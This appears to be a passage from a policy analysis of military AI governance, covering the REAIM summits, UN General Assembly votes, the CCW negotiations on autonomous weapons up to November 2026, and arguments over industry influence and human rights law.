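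Some governments that voted for the resolution wanted a stronger text. Egypt, which belongs to the group of states that prepared the resolution, complained that the text didn't cover human control in enough depth and gave AI's opportunities the same weight as its dangers. Mexico also wanted clearer language on human control. Neither country is on Spain's list of endorsers.

The exchanges in June 2026 were open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as states, so REAIM is no longer the only forum that includes people from outside government. According to Klare, participants considered measures ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of them, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. China accused the United States, which did not attend, of weak oversight of its AI companies. The closest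 participants came to a result was broad agreement that further consultations would be useful.

On 30 October 2026 the committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour (Nguyen, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. From its name, the dialogue appears to be something more regular than a single three-day meeting, but less than the open-ended working group that many states had in mind in June. The sponsors chose not to wait until November, when the parties to the CCW were to decide the future of the talks on autonomous weapons.

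Ten days before this vote, the Associated Press reported on a separate UN initiative. The story, carried by ABC News as *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), describes a forum that the research institute UNIDIR was about to launch. The forum belongs to the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR had announced on the last day of the Geneva exchanges, as its *A new home for AI governance* (2026) records. The Assembly did not vote to create the forum, and governments can take part without endorsing anything.

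The story calls it the first international forum on the issue, which overlooks three REAIM summits. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, was vague about what the forum would do but said that all five major nuclear powers, including Russia and the United States, have helped to fund the centre. Both governments will evidently pay for research and discussion at the UN while voting against a process run by UN member states.

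### Has support fallen?

The number of endorsers fell from 61 to 35. The departure of the United States was certainly a loss of support for REAIM, but the rest of the drop has several possible causes.

Strained relations between the United States and its allies probably explain some of it. The ten late endorsements are consistent with governments waiting to see what others did. But 24 of NATO's 32 members had endorsed by July, so most allies were willing to do so without the United States. Poland and the three Baltic states had not endorsed, and they have strong reasons not to annoy the United States while Russia is at war nearby. However, Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed.

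The summit's delay from September 2025 to February 2026 is a weaker explanation. At least 80 states still came to Spain, and the new date does not explain why some of them then declined to endorse the document. Meeting on the original date would not have meant a friendlier White House either, since the Trump administration took office in January 2025.

Because of the delay, the summit took place after the Assembly had scheduled its own talks, so a government that preferred the UN could skip the Pathways to Action without seeming indifferent to the subject. China and Mexico may well have done this. But most of REAIM's core supporters have treated the UN as an addition to the summits, not a replacement. Of the 22 states named on the 2024 draft that first brought military AI to the UN, all but Brazil and the United States later endorsed the Pathways to Action.

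The content of the document probably mattered more than its timing. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them if their adversaries do not. Giacomo Persi Paoli, also of UNIDIR, had warned in 2024 that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off.

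If that is right, "falling support" is a misleading description. The 61 governments that endorsed the Blueprint agreed to very little about their own forces, and nobody knows how many of them would have accepted the Pathways to Action's clauses on testing and audit trails in 2024. The UN votes suggest that interest in discussing military AI has held steady or grown slightly. Far fewer governments are ready to endorse specific practices, and the summit in A Coruña was the first test of how many would.

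### Endorsement and conduct

These figures don't measure how armed forces use AI. Ukraine endorsed the Blueprint while it was rolling out AI-enabled drones. Klare reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, during air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026. By then the United States had endorsed two of the documents and declined the third, but that record doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets.

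A state that declines to endorse may still have its own rules. The US delegate told the First Committee that the American military was the first in the world to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. Both are older than REAIM and remained in effect after the United States stayed off Spain's list of endorsers. An endorser may also have no relevant forces. Iceland and Panama have no armies, but each counts as much in the total of 45 as France or the United Kingdom.

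## What the summits achieved compared with the UN talks on autonomous weapons

REAIM produced documents faster than the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, but its task was easier. It adopted three in its first three years. The CCW talks began nine years before REAIM and have so far produced 11 guiding principles, a report and a November 2026 agreement to keep working until 2028.

| | REAIM | CCW talks |
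|---|---|---|
| Scope | All military uses of AI | Autonomous weapons |
| Participants | Invited governments, companies, researchers and campaigners | 128 parties, with other states and campaigners as observers |
| Decision rule | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Consensus of the parties |
| Legal ambition | Voluntary documents | An "instrument" that may or may not be binding |
| Speed | First document five months after the Dutch announced a summit | First principles five years after the first meeting |
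| Products | Three documents, the latest with 45 endorsers | Principles (2019), a report (2026) and a new mandate |

REAIM covers many more uses of AI than the UN talks, but its commitments on each use are much weaker than a treaty's would be. A government can agree to "encourage" clear chains of command without changing its practices, so it has little reason to dispute the clause. A treaty might ban weapons that some of the negotiating governments are already building, so those governments will dispute its wording in detail.

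A fairer comparison is between the voluntary texts on each side. The CCW's 2019 principles were no more binding than the Call to Action and took far longer, but Russia, China and the United States all accepted them. REAIM was quick partly because it didn't need Russia's agreement. It could also borrow from the CCW. The 2019 principles already stated that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and the Blueprint says the same in nearly the same words.

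The CCW's consensus rule and the prospect of binding law probably explain most of the difference. Dutch diplomacy can't explain it, because the Netherlands chaired the CCW's expert group from 2024 to 2026 while it was helping to run REAIM.

### The CCW talks up to October 2026

The parties first agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up the Group of Governmental Experts. In November 2023 they told the group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UNODA, 2025). This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records a request to finish early, preferably before the end of 2025.

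The group missed that date. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks. Delegations skipped the general debate and set the dates of the next year's sessions.

Meanwhile, more states became willing to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW.

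The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, called the agreement among 128 states an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners, however, accused leading countries of stalling.

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The previous year's resolution, which won 156 votes, mentioned only "a view to future negotiation".

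The 163 votes for the resolution on autonomous weapons were only eight fewer than the committee gave the next day to the resolution on military AI, which asked only for dialogue. Most governments evidently see no need to choose between the two subjects. But voting for negotiations at the UN is easy, and it doesn't commit a government to accepting any binding rules they produce.

### The November 2026 conference

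The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. A protocol is a binding treaty attached to the CCW. The convention has five, the latest from 2003.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of talks a year for two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed a 2028 protocol early in the week. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives almost the same figure.

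Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and much of the bargaining then took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty made concessions during the final night. They first turned the protocol into an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone.

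The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Associated Press also reports the word "elaborate" and the 2028 date. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to Reuters.

This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, under which the experts could only formulate elements for an instrument. They can now write the instrument itself, but any party can still block it or insist that it remain voluntary.

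Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the outcome. Reuters attributes the weakening to Russia. The two accounts are compatible, because the United States had voted against negotiations in October and, according to Løvold, helped dilute earlier drafts, while the objections reported from the last hours came from Russia.

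Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That assessment seems about right, since the talks could have ended with no mandate.

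Some observers now want a process outside the CCW, where no single country could block a treaty. In A Coruña, the willing governments adopted a more specific REAIM document than before, but the United States and China did not endorse it. This suggests that a treaty written by willing governments alone might well be clear and strict but bind few of the countries that make the most advanced weapons. It could still be worth having if it influenced what other armies buy, but nothing in REAIM's record shows that it would.

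Support for negotiating a treaty grew while the REAIM summits were taking place, although campaigners had long worried that the summits would draw attention away from one. Support might have grown faster without the summits, but the governments that held up the talks in Geneva object to binding rules in principle, and that objection did not come from the summits.

### Has REAIM changed what armed forces do?

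Most of the evidence comes from governments' own accounts. UNIDIR gathered them in 2025 at five regional consultations in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, some partly online. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises the discussions, all of which Afina, who wrote it, attended. Officials described their national policies, looked back at the first two summits and suggested what REAIM should do next. They also joined people from companies, universities and campaign groups in working through a fictional scenario in which an army buys AI, uses it and has to respond when something goes wrong.

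Participants told UNIDIR that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed national policies and strategies, and that REAIM had informed legal reviews of new weapons. Participants in Nairobi noted that many African strategies on military AI had emerged in 2024 and 2025, and took this as a sign that REAIM's 2024 consultations had an effect.

These statements deserve some weight, because officials know what they were reading when they drafted a strategy. But "informed" could mean that an official copied a clause on testing from the Blueprint, or only that someone mentioned the summit in a meeting. The study does not name any government or quote any rule in its passages on REAIM's impact. South Korea and Spain, which each hosted a summit, funded the research, and the officials were speaking at meetings that REAIM's organisers had convened.

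Many of the changes might have happened without the summits. By 2024 militaries were using AI in Ukraine and Gaza, and the General Assembly had taken up the subject, so defence ministries had other reasons to write a strategy. The duty to conduct legal reviews of weapons is older than the summits. Afina also lists good practices that governments described, such as a unit in one country's armed forces that checks whether their AI complies with humanitarian law, but does not attribute them to REAIM.

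If endorsers turn out to have better rules than other states, the rules may have come before the endorsement. Several governments said they had found it easier to endorse a document because they already had a national policy, and others gave the lack of one as a reason for holding back.

The study documents no change in how an armed force tests, buys or uses AI. A purchasing manual that cited the Pathways to Action, or a test that an army added because of it, would be much stronger evidence, but the study includes neither. The study also predates the Pathways to Action, and a ministry could easily need more than a few months to rewrite its procurement rules.

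The United Kingdom endorsed the Pathways to Action, under which states should include testing requirements in their purchasing. Eight months later, Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, still urged the government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing. The country plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. British forces may already test some systems thoroughly, but the endorsement had evidently not guaranteed that testing would be mandatory.

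REAIM's effects on diplomacy are easier to document. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, later proposed the first UN resolution on military AI, and the consultations gave officials from countries with little AI of their own a chance to exchange views. Most of the states consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad. In the scenario exercise, participants pointed out that a commander who sees a "success rate" on a program needs to know what counts as success. They also warned that a buyer in a poorer country might have no legal recourse against a foreign supplier after a failure. These are sensible points to settle before signing a contract, but it is unknown whether any contract has changed as a result.

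The study also shows that a state's failure to endorse the Blueprint can have administrative causes. A few governments first saw the text at the summit itself, although others had commented on a draft online. Some had no ministry clearly responsible for military AI, and in some capitals separate invitations to different ministries caused friction. Other reasons were substantive. Several Latin American and Caribbean states feared that the nuclear clause would lend legitimacy to nuclear weapons, nearly the opposite of the nuclear powers' objection to such language.

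### Arguments for and against the summits

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in February 2026, defend REAIM as a way to connect UN diplomats with armies. They argue that the diplomats concentrate on restrictions, while armies want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively. Without that connection, diplomats may write rules that do not fit the technology, and armies will adopt it under haphazard policies without learning from one another. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to keep the summits going and invite the United States and China, without worrying too much about whether those two take part. REAIM could also take over some of the training and assistance that the US-led Political Declaration used to provide.

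This argument supports having such a forum, but it describes the existing one less well. Many officials at UNIDIR's consultations felt that the defence sector had been left out of the conversation, which is a problem for a forum meant to reach the military. It matters less that great powers are missing from the list of endorsers, at least for the kind of help Horowitz and Kahn have in mind, because a country that buys a surveillance drone can use advice on testing it whether or not the United States has endorsed that advice.

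Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) criticises speakers at the A Coruña summit for often promising "AI solutions" without explaining what problem they would solve, and the opening panel for recommending shorter military procurement to keep pace with the technology. The article objects that procurement is slow partly because armies use it to check that systems are safe and fit for use. If a ministry halves the time for buying targeting software, it may cut the tests that would have exposed a fault.

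Slow procurement is risky too. An army that takes six years to approve a program may field one that is long out of date, or its soldiers may start using unapproved commercial tools. The panel was only one part of the summit. Just Security praises the Pathways to Action for clear, practical recommendations on testing and procurement, so the hype on stage did not carry over into the text that governments endorsed.

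Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun are more concerned about who gives the advice. In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), they warn that companies' involvement in REAIM and the UN talks could become undue influence over policies and standards. Governments insist that they alone will make the decisions. Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control is not enough, because officials also need the knowledge to judge what a company tells them. For example, a government has little real freedom to decide if the only person in the room who understands a test works for the company that has to pass it.

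Keeping companies out would not solve this, because officials would know even less about the products. Blanchard and Bruun accept that involving industry has clear advantages, and governments told UNIDIR that meeting companies was one of the most valuable parts of REAIM. The better remedy is to bring in more independent engineers and disclose who proposed what. The risk is probably greatest for the countries that most need REAIM's help, because they have the fewest experts.

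Human rights groups have a different complaint about companies. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) is about the UN's June 2026 exchange on military AI, not REAIM, but much of its criticism concerns the wider debate. It found that delegates said little about regulating the firms that supply the software. This complaint is compatible with the SIPRI essay, since a government can take less advice from a company and impose more duties on it.

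Joris and colleagues' main objection is that delegates at the exchange talked mostly about humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, and treated data as a technical matter. A program that picks out suspects may depend on years of intercepted calls and face scans, many collected in peacetime, when the right to privacy plainly applies. Joris and colleagues also fear that initiatives on "responsible" and "ethical" use will make people forget that binding human rights law already covers military AI.

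Some of this criticism applies to REAIM. The Blueprint refers to human rights law but does not specify what that law would require of a data set. The organisers could answer that stronger language would lose them support, since India and the United States object to human rights law in this context. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024, because neither country endorsed the Pathways to Action and the organisers therefore have less support to lose.

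Governments raised a more practical problem at the UNIDIR consultations. Many prefer to hold talks between states at the UN, and some lack the staff and money to follow several processes properly. According to SIPRI, the new UN dialogues on military AI will take place in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, during the same years as the extended CCW talks. The Nairobi summit is in April 2027. A foreign ministry with one official for all of this will have to skip something, and REAIM is the easiest to skip because it makes no binding decisions.
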